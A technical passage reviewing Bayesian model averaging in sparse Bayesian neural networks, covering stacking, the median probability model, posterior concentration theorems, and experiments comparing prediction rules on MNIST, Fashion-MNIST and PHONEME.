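The average's NLL is below the members' mean of 0.54, by Jensen's inequality. Its ECE is worse than either member's because the averaged prediction is 45% for days on which it rains 60% of the time and 20% for days on which it rains 10% of the time. More generally, the confidence of an averaged prediction never exceeds the mean confidence of its members. Averaging therefore tends to improve calibration if the members are overconfident and to worsen it if they are already calibrated.

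### Optimality under a correct model

A second argument compares full averaging with every possible prediction, at the price of a much stronger assumption. Suppose the true weights and configuration really are a random draw from the prior, and the labels really follow the likelihood. Then, given the training data, the label of a new input has exactly the distribution p(y | x, D) that full averaging computes. Call it p̄. Adding and subtracting log p̄ shows that any other prediction q has the expected log loss

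E[−log q(y)] = E[−log p̄(y)] + KL(p̄ || q)

The KL divergence is never negative, so no prediction has a lower expected log loss than p̄. In the earlier example with configurations A and B, full averaging gave "yes" a probability of 0.6, and one setting of A gave it 0.9. If the posterior is right, predicting 0.6 has an expected log loss of 0.67 and predicting 0.9 has an expected log loss of 0.98. The averaged prediction is also calibrated under this assumption, since "yes" is correct in 60% of the cases for which p̄ is 0.6. Choosing the class with the largest averaged probability also gives the highest expected accuracy.

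Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) state in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that averaging is optimal on average over truths drawn from the prior. It need not be optimal for the one truth behind a particular data set, and it loses the guarantee if the prior is wrong. They illustrate how much the prior can matter with a parameter whose estimate lies between −1 and 1, under a normal prior with a scale of 10. Widening the scale to 100 or 1,000 hardly changes the fit, because the prior is essentially flat over the relevant range either way, but it divides the model's posterior probability by about 10 or 100, respectively.

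In a sparse network, the same thing happens at every open connection. If the slab is already wide, widening it tenfold divides the odds of a configuration with k additional connections by about 10^k. The slab's width can therefore change the weights in the average enormously while barely affecting any member's predictions. Choosing the prior inclusion probability and the slab's width from the data, as Hubin and Storvik do, is less arbitrary, but the
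resulting prior can still be wrong.

The likelihood can be wrong as well. It treats the training labels as independent given the inputs, so if a data set has many near-copies of the same picture, the same evidence is counted repeatedly and the posterior becomes too narrow. Finally, the theorem applies to the exact posterior. Jensen's inequality still holds when averaging over a mean-field approximation, but optimality is no longer guaranteed.

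### Minka's objection

Statisticians call a problem M-closed if the process that generated the data is on the list of models, and M-open if it is not and nobody can write it down. Bayesian averaging suits the M-closed case. Domingos (2000) found in experiments that Bayesian averaging did worse than other ways of combining classifiers. In response, Minka (2002) explained in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* what goes wrong when the process is not on the list.

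Minka describes Bayesian averaging as "soft model selection". It assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data, and it spreads its weight only to reflect uncertainty about which one. In his example, each hypothesis is one of three overlapping circles, and points in a plane belong to class "o" if they lie inside at least two of the circles. An equal vote of the three classifies every point correctly. Bayesian averaging instead moves its weight to the circle that fits best, so its accuracy on new points falls as the training set grows.

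Minka notes that even with error rates of 20% and 19.99%, all the weight eventually goes to the slightly better hypothesis. On 60,000 training cases, that difference is six errors. Suppose there are two classes and each hypothesis gives a probability of 0.8 to the class it picks. Each case that only one hypothesis gets right multiplies its odds against the other by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a lead of six cases produces odds of 4^6, or 4,096 to 1.

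Wilson accepts the argument but doubts that the collapse of the posterior harms neural networks. A modern network can express so many functions that one of its settings may be close to the truth, in which case collapse is desirable. He adds that deep ensembles collapse in the same way, because each member is trained to find a setting that fits the data best. For sparse configurations, whether collapse does harm depends largely on the width of the layout. Three small networks can fit side by side within hidden layers of 400 and 600 units, and the output layer can add up their scores, so a vote among small networks is roughly a single configuration of a large one. However, a spike-and-slab prior makes that configuration less probable because it has about three times as many connections as one small network.

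One guarantee survives even if every model is wrong. The probability of the data under the average, p(D), is a sum over models and is at least as large as any one of its terms, so for every model M_k

−log p(D) ≤ −log p(D | M_k) − log p(M_k)

The left side is the total log loss from predicting the training labels one at a time and updating the posterior after each. It exceeds the total loss of the best single model by at most minus the log of that model's prior probability. With ten equally probable models, this maximum excess is 2.3 for the whole data set, however large. For the configurations of the digit network, the bound is too loose to be useful. If the prior inclusion probability is 0.1, a configuration with a tenth of its connections on has a prior probability of about e^−181,900. Over 60,000 pictures, the bound then permits an excess loss of 3.0 per picture, which is more than the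 loss of 2.3 from giving every digit equal probability.

### Stacking

Minka's own remedy is to apply Bayesian averaging to combinations of the hypotheses, so that the equal vote becomes one of the candidates. Stacking goes further and drops the posterior weights altogether. It gives each model the weight that makes the combined prediction best on data that the models have not seen. Wolpert introduced it in 1992 for point predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole predictive distributions. Their weights are non-negative, add up to one and maximise

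(1/n) Σ_i log Σ_k w_k p(y_i | y_−i, M_k)

Here p(y_i | y_−i, M_k) is the probability that model k assigns to observation i after fitting to all the other observations. Refitting every model n times would be slow, so Yao and colleagues approximate these probabilities by reweighting draws from a single fit to all the data.

A modified example with networks A and B can show the difference. A now gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on 51% of cases and 0.2 on the rest, while B does the reverse. Both networks are already fixed, so leaving out an observation does not change their predictions. In the table, A and B have equal prior probabilities, and the observed cases match these proportions exactly.

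| Method | Cases seen | Weight on A | NLL on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0 | 0.500 | 0.598 |
| Bayesian averaging | 100 | 0.953 | 0.787 |
| Bayesian averaging | 1,000 | above 0.999 | 0.842 |
| Stacking | 100 or 1,000 | 0.516 | 0.598 |

After 100 cases, A leads by two, and each case in its favour multiplies its odds by 4.5, so the odds are about 20 to 1. After 1,000 cases, the average puts nearly all its weight on A. The stacking weight stays near one half because it is chosen to maximise the mixture's score, and B's successes on the cases that A gets wrong raise that score.

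Under mild conditions, the held-out score converges to the score on new data as the sample size grows, so stacking finds the best weighted average of the candidate models. That average may still be far from the true distribution. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, repeats a limitation that Yao and colleagues acknowledge: a weighted sum of distributions cannot reproduce a true distribution that arises in another way, such as through a convolution (the distribution of a sum of independent quantities). *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) cites theoretical work suggesting that stacking could be more robust than Bayesian averaging, possibly because it relies on held-out predictions.

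Stacking all 2^559,600 configurations is impossible because each needs its own held-out predictions and weight. Stacking is practical for a few fitted networks or posteriors, but it does not specify how to average within each of them.

### The median probability model

A user who can run only one network wants the best single substitute for the average. The most probable configuration seems the natural choice, but Barbieri and Berger (2004), in *Optimal predictive model selection*, showed that in linear regression it is often the median probability model instead. They measured each model by its expected squared error beyond that of full averaging. Under their conditions, this excess is a sum with one term per variable:

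R = Σ_i β_i² q_i (l_i − p_i)²

Here β_i is the posterior mean of the variable's coefficient in the full model, q_i is the mean square of the variable in future data, p_i is its inclusion probability, and l_i is 1 if the chosen model includes it and 0 if not. Full averaging replaces l_i with p_i, which makes R zero. With a single model and p_i = 0.7, including the variable adds 0.09 β_i² q_i to R, and leaving it out adds 0.49 β_i² q_i. Each variable can be decided separately, so the single model with the smallest R includes the variables whose p_i exceeds one half. This is the median probability model. The added error from using one model instead of averaging is negligible if all inclusion probabilities are near 0 or 1, and it is largest for variables with big effects and inclusion probabilities near one half.

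Barbieri and Berger found the rule useful even when the conditions of the proof did not hold. In a data set with 13 observations and four correlated variables, the inclusion probabilities were 0.95, 0.73, 0.43 and 0.55, so the median probability model kept the first, second and fourth variables. Its excess loss was 0.18, the lowest of the 16 possible models. The most probable model kept only the first two variables and had an excess loss of 8.19. Barbieri and Berger also compared actual losses under three priors in a simulation that fitted polynomials to a curve that no polynomial matches exactly. With 30 observations, the expected loss was 0.88 to 0.99 for the most probable model, 0.80 to 0.89 for the median probability model and 0.81 to 0.85 for averaging. The median probability model slightly beat averaging under two of the priors, which can happen because none of the candidate models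 was the true one.

A neural network breaks most of the conditions of the proof.

| Condition in the proof | What happens in a network |
|---|---|
| The prediction is linear in the coefficients. | Weights in successive layers multiply each other and pass through non-linear functions. |
| The loss is squared error. | Classifiers usually aim at log loss. |
| Future inputs are uncorrelated, in the sense that the mean product of any two is zero. | Neighbouring pixels are correlated, and so are the outputs of hidden neurons. |
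| Removing a variable leaves the estimated coefficients of the others unchanged. | The best value of a weight depends on which other connections are on. |
| The set selected by the 0.5 rule is one of the allowed models. | Any pattern of switches is allowed, but some patterns do not connect the inputs to the outputs. |

The problem in the last row can leave the median probability model with no path from input to output. Suppose one input can reach the output through any of three hidden neurons, and exactly one of these routes is open in each draw from the posterior, with equal probability. Every connection then has an inclusion probability of one third. The median probability model removes them all, so its output no longer depends on the input, although every draw has a working route. Hubin and Storvik note that the median probability model needs at least one path through all the layers on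 which every inclusion probability exceeds 0.5. If there is none, they suggest using the most probable configuration or lowering the threshold, but they did not test either.

The rule can also err in the other direction. If a path runs through three connections that are each on independently with probability 0.6, the median probability model keeps the path open, although the path is open in only 22% of draws.

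Regression has a milder version of the missing-path problem. Barbieri and Berger describe k nearly identical variables, with k at least three, where a model may contain at most one of them. Each has an inclusion probability of about 1/k, so the median probability model drops them all and predicts very badly. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (Barbieri, Berger and colleagues, 2018) analyses exact copies where a model may contain several. With a suitable prior, the best single model depends on the probability that at least one copy is included, whereas the median rule uses each copy's own probability and so includes all of them or none. If each copy has an inclusion probability of 0.4 but at least one is present with probability 0.8, for example, the median rule wrongly drops them all. In practice, Barbieri and colleagues expect correlation to harm the median probability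 model only slightly, and less than it harms the most probable model. Their favourable result for copies relies on a prior that accounts for the correlations between variables. They warn that under independent priors, such as those of the LBBNN, a model's probability depends strongly on how many copies it contains, even though the extra copies add nothing.

### Different configurations, same function

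Reordering the hidden neurons within a layer creates far more copies, because it changes no prediction. Layers of 400 and 600 neurons have 400! × 600! possible reorderings, a number with 2,277 digits, and most of them turn a sparse configuration into a different one.

Switches that have no effect add further duplicates, because two draws can differ in thousands of connections and still give identical predictions for every picture. Each neuron in the second hidden layer of the digit network has ten outgoing connections. If each connection is on with probability 0.1, all ten are off for 35% of these neurons, or about 209 of the 600. Each of those neurons has 400 incoming connections, so about 84,000 switches make no difference to the output.

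Identical members add nothing to an average. Wilson argues that two settings of the weights are largely redundant if they fit equally well but represent similar functions. A count of distinct configurations therefore overstates the diversity of an average, and so does the share of switches on which two draws differ. The relevant measure is how far the draws' predictions differ, which enters both Jensen's inequality and the variance formula in the first section.

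The symmetry also affects the four prediction rules. Under the exact posterior, all 240,000 connections between the two hidden layers have the same inclusion probability. If that probability is below one half, as expected in a sparse network, the median probability model removes all of these connections. The posterior mean network does little better, because all neurons in a layer have the same mean weights and the layer acts like one neuron repeated many times. Full averaging is unaffected because each draw is a complete network. The rules that need less computation work in practice only because the fitted approximation settles on one arrangement of the neurons. A more faithful approximation to the posterior could therefore make their predictions worse.

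Sun, Song and Liang (2021), in *Consistent Sparse Deep Learning*, choose one representative from each group of equivalent networks. They map every network to its representative by reordering neurons and, where the activation function permits, changing signs or rescaling weights. They define inclusion probabilities only after this mapping, which makes it meaningful to ask whether the same connection is included in two draws.

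### Concentration theorems

With enough data, does the posterior over sparse networks find the right function? Polson and Ročková (2018), in *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, proved that it does in a regression problem where the outcome is f_0(x) plus normal noise. Here f_0 is an unknown function of p inputs with smoothness α, a number that is higher for smoother functions. The network uses rectified linear units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, and the prior is spike-and-slab. As the number of observations n grows, almost all the posterior probability moves to networks whose typical distance from f_0 is at most of the order

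ε_n = n^(−α/(2α + p)) × (a power of log n)

Apart from the logarithm, this is the minimax rate, meaning that no method's worst-case error over functions of that smoothness can shrink faster. The user does not need to know α in advance, and the posterior gives more probability to networks no larger than the task requires.

The rate is slow for pictures. Halving the error takes about 5.7 times as much data with one input and α = 2, but with 784 inputs and α = 1 it takes 2^786 times as much, a factor with 237 digits. If a network learns to recognize digits from 60,000 pictures, the pictures must have some structure that this notion of smoothness doesn't cover.

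Sun and colleagues proved a similar theorem for a prior whose spike is a very narrow normal distribution, with the number of inputs allowed to grow with the data. Their conditions require the prior inclusion probability to shrink so quickly that the expected number of open connections goes to zero. The prior inclusion probability of 0.135 in Hubin and Storvik's 2019 version would give the digit network about 76,000 open connections on average. The theorem does not support such a value, but it cannot rule it out at a particular sample size either, because its conditions are asymptotic.

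Sun and colleagues also show that the 0.5 rule recovers the true sparse structure as the data grow. For this result, they additionally assume that any network that predicts almost like the true one has, after the mapping, almost the same connections. This is a strong assumption because many different connection patterns can approximate the same function. If it holds, every inclusion probability converges to 0 or 1, so eventually there is no uncertainty about the configuration left to average over.

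These theorems are about exact posteriors. In 2020, Chérief-Abdellatif and, separately, Bai and colleagues proved convergence rates for variational approximations, which people can compute in practice. Hubin and Storvik observe that Bai and colleagues' guidance on choosing the prior inclusion probability is valid only when the slab variance is fixed and the number of parameters goes to infinity.

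A convergence rate gives no reason to prefer averaging to using a single network. Sun and colleagues bound the average error of draws from the posterior, and a bound with the same rate holds for any single network in the region where the posterior concentrates. A single draw lies in that region with high probability.

A concentration rate also does not show that the posterior has the right width. Suppose we estimate a mean from n observations, and the correct standard error is 1/√n. A posterior centred on the sample mean with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n concentrates at the optimal rate, yet its 95% intervals contain the truth only 67% of the time, however large n becomes. A posterior with all its mass on the sample mean also concentrates at the optimal rate, although it represents no uncertainty. Concentration does have a weaker implication for calibration, because if the predicted class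 probabilities converge to the true ones, the gap between confidence and accuracy must vanish too. But this holds only in the limit, and it applies to both an average and a single network that converges. Sun and colleagues left the calibration of their sparse networks to later work.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning*, Wang and Ročková (2020) treat the convergence rate as a prerequisite and prove a separate result about coverage, that certain posterior intervals from sparse networks contain the truth as often as they should once n is large. For the proof, they keep every connection in the top layer switched on, so the configuration is uncertain only in the layers below. The result covers the unknown function's average over the observed inputs and its average square, but not its value at one new input, which is what a user of the network wants to predict.

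## Experiments that change only the prediction rule

In theory, full averaging is preferable if the posterior is right, but the theory does not establish how much worse predictions from a single configuration are. The most direct way to measure this is to fit one posterior, predict from it under several rules and compare the results on the same test cases. Hubin and Storvik did this with the four rules described above. The rules share the same prior, training data and fitted values, so none of these can explain a difference in their results.

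### Three data sets and ten runs

Hubin and Storvik used three data sets. MNIST is the collection of handwritten digits from the earlier examples. Fashion-MNIST has the same format, but its pictures show ten kinds of clothing, shoes and bags. Both have 60,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures. PHONEME contains recordings of five speech sounds, such as the "sh" in "she", with 256 numbers describing each recording. It has 3,500 training cases and 1,000 test cases.

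Every network has two hidden layers, with 400 and 600 neurons. For PHONEME, this gives 256 × 400 + 400 × 600 + 600 × 5 = 345,400 connections, or about 99 per training case, compared with nine per training picture for the other two data sets. If the rule of thumb from regression also holds for networks, averaging should help most on PHONEME, which has the most connections per training case.

Hubin and Storvik ran the whole procedure ten times independently and reported the median of each result, along with the lowest and highest accuracy. They also reported density, which is 100% for full averaging with ten draws. This figure doesn't fit the definition in the 2023 version of their work, where density is the share of connections that are on in at least one draw. Each MNIST draw uses only 9% of the connections, so ten draws can use at most 90%. The 100% makes more sense as the share of connections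 that the user must store.

### Accuracy under each rule

The table gives the median accuracy of the mean-field LBBNN.

| Rule | Draws | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | PHONEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches and weights sampled | 1 | 0.968 | 0.864 | 0.913 |
| Full averaging | 10 | 0.981 | 0.883 | 0.927 |
| Posterior mean network | none | 0.981 | 0.882 | 0.925 |
| Median probability model, sampled weights | 1 | 0.969 | 0.867 | 0.923 |
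| Median probability model, sampled weights | 10 | 0.980 | 0.883 | 0.925 |
| Median probability model, mean weights | none | 0.981 | 0.880 | 0.925 |

Averaging ten draws instead of using one raises accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on MNIST, 1.9 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.4 on PHONEME. But the median probability model with mean weights, which is a single sparse network, comes within 0.3 points of full averaging on every data set. Most of the gain from averaging therefore comes from cancelling noise that the sampling introduced. The single network uses 7.9% of the connections on MNIST, 10.8% on Fashion-MNIST and 30.7% on PHONEME.

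In the single-draw results, fixing the switches at their median values while still sampling the weights raises accuracy by 0.1 points on MNIST, 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.0 on PHONEME. Also fixing the weights at their means adds another 1.2, 1.3 and 0.2 points. Most of the accuracy lost to sampling therefore comes from the weights on the two image datasets and from the switches on PHONEME, as one would expect if PHONEME's 3,500 training cases leave more doubt about the configuration than the image datasets' 60,000.

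The configurations vary from draw to draw. On MNIST, an average draw uses 9.0% of the connections and the median probability model uses 7.9%, so the draw must include at least 6,000 connections that that model leaves out. On PHONEME, the densities are 37.1% and 30.7%, so an average draw must include at least 22,000 such connections. These differences have almost no effect on accuracy once ten draws are averaged. Many of the varying connections are probably redundant, or have small effects that cancel.

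Averaging over weights alone can also produce this kind of gain. Hubin and Storvik also trained a dense Bayesian network with a normal prior on each weight and no switches. Averaging ten draws instead of using one raised its accuracy from 0.965 to 0.984 on MNIST and from 0.864 to 0.893 on Fashion-MNIST. These gains are larger than the LBBNN's, although the dense network has only one configuration.

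Predicting with mean weights can be less accurate than averaging, however. On Fashion-MNIST, the dense network reached an accuracy of 0.886 with mean weights, and its ten runs ranged from 0.882 to 0.888. With averaging over ten draws, the runs ranged from 0.890 to 0.894, so the worst averaged run beat the best run with mean weights. The gap was wider for a network with a horseshoe prior, which pulls most weights close to zero without switching them off. On MNIST, that network reached 0.982 with ten draws and 0.966 with mean weights.

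The LBBNN shows a smaller gap of this kind when its inclusion probabilities have a joint normal distribution, the variant that Hubin and Storvik advise against. On Fashion-MNIST, full averaging reached 0.879. Fixing the switches lowered this to 0.877, and fixing the weights too lowered it to 0.871. Averaging over weights again mattered more than averaging over configurations.

### How much of a difference is noise

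A measured accuracy depends on which test cases happen to be in the test set. If the true accuracy is a and the test set has n independent cases, the standard error is

√(a(1 − a)/n)

An accuracy of 0.98 on 10,000 images has a standard error of √(0.98 × 0.02/10,000) = 0.0014, or 14 images. The standard error is about 0.003 for an accuracy of 0.88 on the same number of images, and about 0.008 for the 1,000 PHONEME cases. Ten training runs do not reduce this error, because all ten use the same test set.

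If two rules were tested on separate sets of 10,000 images, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of 0.0020. The gain from ten draws over one on MNIST is 130 images, or 0.013, which is far larger than this standard error, but the gap of 0.001 between full averaging and the median probability model with sampled weights is only half of it. Rounding makes that gap more uncertain, since a difference of 0.001 between rounded accuracies could represent anything from almost zero to almost 20 images.

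The standard error for separate test sets is too large here, because both rules are tested on the same images and make many of the same mistakes. Only the images that one rule gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If only the first rule is right on b images and only the second is right on c, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is about √(b + c)/n when b and c are similar. If each rule is right on 50 images that the other gets wrong, the standard error is √100/10,000 = 0.001, which equals the observed gap. Hubin and Storvik do not report b and c, so readers cannot run this test from the published results.

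The results still limit how large the benefit could be. On MNIST, the observed gap is 0.001, and a range of two standard errors around it runs from −0.003 to 0.005, even with the pessimistic standard error. Full averaging might therefore correctly classify up to about 50 more images in 10,000 than the median probability model, but a larger advantage is unlikely. On PHONEME, where configurations should matter most, the experiment gives the least precise estimate of the difference in accuracy, with a range of more than two percentage points in either direction.

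### Abstaining below 95% confidence

Abstention at the 95% threshold can show differences in confidence that accuracy does not. Both rules in the table average ten draws from the mean-field LBBNN.

| Data set | Rule | Cases decided | Accuracy on decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Full averaging | 8,322 of 10,000 | 0.999 |
| MNIST | Median probability model, sampled weights | 8,444 of 10,000 | 0.999 |
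| Fashion-MNIST | Full averaging | 4,946 of 10,000 | 0.995 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Median probability model, sampled weights | 5,025 of 10,000 | 0.995 |
| PHONEME | Full averaging | 690 of 1,000 | 0.992 |
| PHONEME | Median probability model, sampled weights | 757 of 1,000 | 0.984 |

Full averaging decides fewer cases on all three data sets. The gap of 67 on PHONEME is 3.4 standard errors even if we treat the two counts as coming from separate test sets, so chance in the choice of test cases is unlikely to explain it. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because Hubin and Storvik report the range over the ten runs for accuracy but not for the number of cases decided.

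Hubin and Storvik also fitted versions of the LBBNN in which the inclusion probabilities have a joint normal distribution, with either a full covariance matrix or a low-rank one that needs fewer parameters. These versions allow a further check on whether varying the configuration causes the extra caution. If it does, the gap should be small wherever the draws hardly differ from the median probability model. Nearly equal density in one draw and the median probability model is a rough sign that they hardly differ.

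| Data set | Approximation | Density, one draw | Density, median probability model | Extra cases decided by median probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mean-field | 9.0% | 7.9% | 122 of 10,000 |
| MNIST | Full covariance | 18.0% | 16.3% | 110 of 10,000 |
| MNIST | Low-rank | 45.0% | 44.9% | 4 of 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mean-field | 12.0% | 10.8% | 79 of 10,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Full covariance | 15.6% | 12.9% | 191 of 10,000 |
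| Fashion-MNIST | Low-rank | 45.6% | 45.5% | 1 of 10,000 |
| PHONEME | Mean-field | 37.1% | 30.7% | 67 of 1,000 |
| PHONEME | Full covariance | 25.5% | 22.5% | 19 of 1,000 |
| PHONEME | Low-rank | 49.7% | 49.7% | 1 of 1,000 |

The median probability model decides more cases in all nine comparisons, and the gap is close to zero in the three where the densities almost coincide. This pattern makes a real difference in confidence much more likely than random variation between runs, although the nine comparisons share three test sets and so are not independent.

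After 50 more passes of training with the inclusion probabilities fixed, the mean-field gap on PHONEME was about the same, with 703 cases decided under full averaging and 772 under the median probability model. The low-rank version on MNIST did not fit the pattern after this additional training, as it had a gap of 279 cases although the densities still differed by only 0.1 percentage points.

A real difference in confidence could still have two causes. Full averaging spreads the predictions over more configurations, which tends to lower the largest probability. But the median probability model can also shift the central prediction, because it removes the less likely connections. The posterior mean network keeps those connections but has no spread, so it could help to separate these explanations. If it decided about as many PHONEME cases as full averaging, the removed connections would be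 the more likely cause. Hubin and Storvik report abstention only for predictions that average ten draws, so their results cannot show which cause is more likely.

It is also unclear whether the extra caution is useful. On PHONEME, full averaging makes about six errors on the cases it decides, and the median probability model makes about twelve. If the median probability model decides the same 690 cases plus 67 others, it gets roughly 90% of those 67 right, although its confidence in each is above 95%. Full averaging would then be right to leave those cases undecided. But six more errors are few, and the gap between accuracies of 0.992 and 0.984 is only about 1.4 standard errors if one treats them as independent. On the two picture collections, the median probability model decides more cases with the same accuracy to three decimal places.

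Raising the threshold also gives fewer decisions with fewer errors. A user of the median probability model could demand 97% confidence instead of 95% and might end up deciding the same 690 PHONEME cases. To show that full averaging is better at telling safe cases from doubtful ones, a study would have to compare the rules at thresholds where they decide equally many cases, but Hubin and Storvik used only the 95% threshold.

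The network's first choice is correct for most of the refused cases. On MNIST, full averaging makes about 190 errors, of which only about eight are among the decided cases. The 1,678 refused cases thus contain about 182 errors, so the first choice is correct for 89% of them. On PHONEME, it is correct for about 78% of the 310 refused cases. Whether refusing these cases is worthwhile depends on how serious an error is relative to the effort of getting a second opinion.

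The differences between prediction rules are much smaller than those between kinds of network. With ten draws on MNIST, the horseshoe network classified 98.2% of the images correctly but was more than 95% confident about only three of the 10,000. Concrete dropout was that confident about 9,581 images and classified 99.5% of them correctly. On PHONEME, the dense Bayesian network with normal priors was that confident about 834 of the 1,000 cases and got about 28 of them wrong, while full averaging with the LBBNN was that confident about 690 and got about six wrong. These networks have different priors and fitted weights, so the comparison cannot show that averaging over configurations caused the differences.

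### One hundred draws and better approximations

Using ten draws may put full averaging at a slight disadvantage, because its draws vary more than those of the median probability model and their average retains more sampling noise. Skaaret-Lund and colleagues averaged 100 draws, which makes the standard error of an averaged probability about a third as large as with ten. Like Hubin and Storvik, they compared full averaging with the median probability model using sampled weights.

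They replaced the speech data with KMNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel pictures of handwritten Japanese characters. It is harder than MNIST because each of its ten classes includes many different forms. They used a fully connected network with the same layout and number of training passes as Hubin and Storvik, and a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. For each network they compared three ways of fitting the LBBNN: the original method with soft switches, direct sampling of each neuron's summed input, and normalizing flows. The table shows the median accuracy over ten runs, in per cent, first for the median probability model and then for full averaging.

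| Network and data set | Soft switches | Summed input | Flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, KMNIST | 89.59 / 89.76 | 90.26 / 90.39 | 91.12 / 91.30 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.10 / 98.14 | 97.95 / 98.08 | 98.36 / 98.42 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 88.76 / 88.74 | 87.82 / 87.94 | 89.70 / 89.80 |
| Convolutional, KMNIST | 95.52 / 95.48 | 94.94 / 95.42 | 95.99 / 96.18 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 99.26 / 99.28 | 99.26 / 99.28 | 99.27 / 99.29 |
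| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 91.31 / 91.26 | 90.40 / 90.73 | 91.54 / 91.71 |

Full averaging is more accurate in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and its mean advantage over all 18 is 0.11 percentage points, or 11 images in 10,000. Most of the individual gaps are too small to be strong evidence. For example, in the fully connected network with flows, full averaging classifies 18 more KMNIST images correctly. That gap would be 1.8 standard errors if only one of the two rules were right on 100 images, and about one standard error if this happened on 300. The fact that most gaps favor full averaging is better evidence than any single gap, although the 18 comparisons use only three test sets.

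The largest gain from full averaging was 0.48 points, for the convolutional network on KMNIST with direct sampling of the summed input. Over the ten runs, the median probability model ranged from 94.73% to 95.16% and full averaging from 95.07% to 95.65%. The two ranges barely overlap, so training noise is unlikely to explain the gap.

The benefit of full averaging also depends on how the approximation was trained. Over the six combinations of network and data set, the mean gain was 0.02 points with soft switches, 0.20 with the summed input and 0.12 with flows. Soft switches and the summed input use the same mean-field family and differ mainly in the training method. Full averaging did worse in three cases, all with soft switches, the method Hubin and Storvik used. Their finding of no accuracy gain may therefore not hold for every LBBNN.

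Improving the fit usually matters more than averaging over configurations. On KMNIST, the fully connected median probability model with flows reached 91.12% accuracy, better than full averaging with either mean-field method. Changing to a convolutional network added almost five points. The flow models were also sparse. The fully connected median probability model kept 9.6% of the connections on KMNIST, 7.4% on MNIST and 9.7% on Fashion-MNIST.

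In the convolutional networks, the median probability model kept between 34% and 37% of the weights. Skaaret-Lund and colleagues attribute this higher density mainly to different starting values and think that these networks could be made about as sparse as the fully connected ones. On MNIST, the sparse convolutional model's accuracy came within 0.03 percentage points of the 99.30% that Louizos and Welling reported for a dense Bayesian network with flows.

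### The ordinary network as a comparison

The median probability model with mean weights has one fixed value per weight, but it differs from an ordinarily trained network. Training adjusted its weights while the switches and weights varied at random, and the posterior determined which connections to keep. Comparing prediction rules within one posterior therefore measures what averaging adds at prediction time, but not what Bayesian training contributed, because every rule benefits from that training.

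Hubin and Storvik also trained an ordinary dense network with the same layout for 250 passes. Its median accuracy on MNIST was 98.1%, the same as full averaging. On Fashion-MNIST it reached 89.5%, compared with 88.3% for full averaging, although its worst run fell to 86.2%. On PHONEME it reached about 92.5%, compared with 92.7% for full averaging. In these experiments, averaging over sparse configurations was not generally more accurate than training one dense network.

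Hubin and Storvik removed the ordinary network's smallest weights until it matched the 7.9% density of the median probability model on MNIST, and its accuracy fell to 19%. When they removed whole neurons instead, accuracy was 78%. They conclude that the Bayesian networks do much better at equal sparsity, but the 19% accuracy suggests that they did not retrain the remaining weights. Frankle and Carbin repeatedly pruned and retrained an ordinary network and reached about 95% on MNIST with roughly 1,300 weights, according to Høyheim and colleagues. A fair test of a single sparse network would use a pruning method of that kind.

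Hubin and Storvik report only accuracy for the ordinary network. They do not report how many cases it, the posterior mean network, or the median probability model with mean weights would decide at 95% confidence. These are the networks a user would run instead of averaging, and the experiments do not show whether their predicted probabilities are trustworthy. Høyheim and colleagues note that Skaaret-Lund and colleagues found better calibration when they took uncertainty about the configuration into account, a result that accuracy cannot confirm or contradict.

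The range of networks is also limited. In the 2023 version, Hubin and Storvik report that their conclusions held on PHONEME for networks of several widths. They also ran the LBBNN on six tabular data sets, including credit applications and measurements of dried beans, but only with the median probability model, so those results don't compare prediction rules.

Finally, all the draws in a run come from one fitted approximation and surround one solution. Averaging predictions across the ten runs, each with its own approximation, would have covered a wider range of solutions. Hubin and Storvik summarised the runs separately, so their results measure the benefit of varying the configuration around one solution.

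## Calibration compared with other trained networks

Høyheim and colleagues supply the calibration scores missing from Hubin and Storvik's comparison with an ordinary network. They report accuracy, ECE and NLL for a newer kind of LBBNN and four other methods of making a network sparse. Three of these methods are Bayesian, and the fourth trains an ordinary network with a penalty on its weights.

### The networks and their settings

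In the newer LBBNN, each hidden layer and the output layer can receive the raw inputs directly. Inputs can therefore skip the hidden layers, and a linear relationship needs no hidden neurons. Høyheim and colleagues count a weight as used only if it lies on an active path, meaning an unbroken chain of open connections from an input to an output. They therefore exclude open connections into neurons that have no open path to an output.

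The ordinary network has the same layout. Its training loss includes an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes most weights towards zero. Høyheim and colleagues then remove every weight smaller than 0.005. Hubin and Storvik's comparisons also included two of the three competing Bayesian methods, the horseshoe prior and Concrete dropout. The third, which Dhahri and colleagues proposed in 2024, fits a normal distribution around a trained solution (a Laplace approximation) and removes the weights whose absence should do the least damage under that approximation.

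Høyheim and colleagues ran each method ten times with different random seeds. They report the median and range of each score, once with all weights and once for the sparse version. For the LBBNN, these are full averaging and the median probability model, respectively. They do not state how many draws they average for each prediction, and averaging only a few leaves sampling noise that raises the NLL.

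The settings also differ between methods. On the handwritten digits, the two fully connected LBBNNs trained for 1,000 and 2,000 passes through the data, while the four other methods trained for 250. Høyheim and colleagues describe a training set and a test set for each problem but no third set for choosing such settings. They also caution that the three other Bayesian methods differ from the LBBNN in too many ways to attribute a better or worse result to one design choice.

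### Why ECE and NLL disagree on the digits

The table shows the median results on MNIST. Where a cell has two values, the first is for the version with all weights and the second is for the sparse version.

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy (%) | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBBNN, mean-field | 1,158 | 96.8 / 96.5 | 0.010 / 0.010 | 0.161 / 0.152 |
| LBBNN, flows | 887 | 96.7 / 96.7 | 0.005 / 0.005 | 0.135 / 0.129 |
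| Ordinary, weakest penalty (λ = 0.01) | 12,276 | 98.3 / 98.4 | 0.008 / 0.008 | 0.050 / 0.055 |
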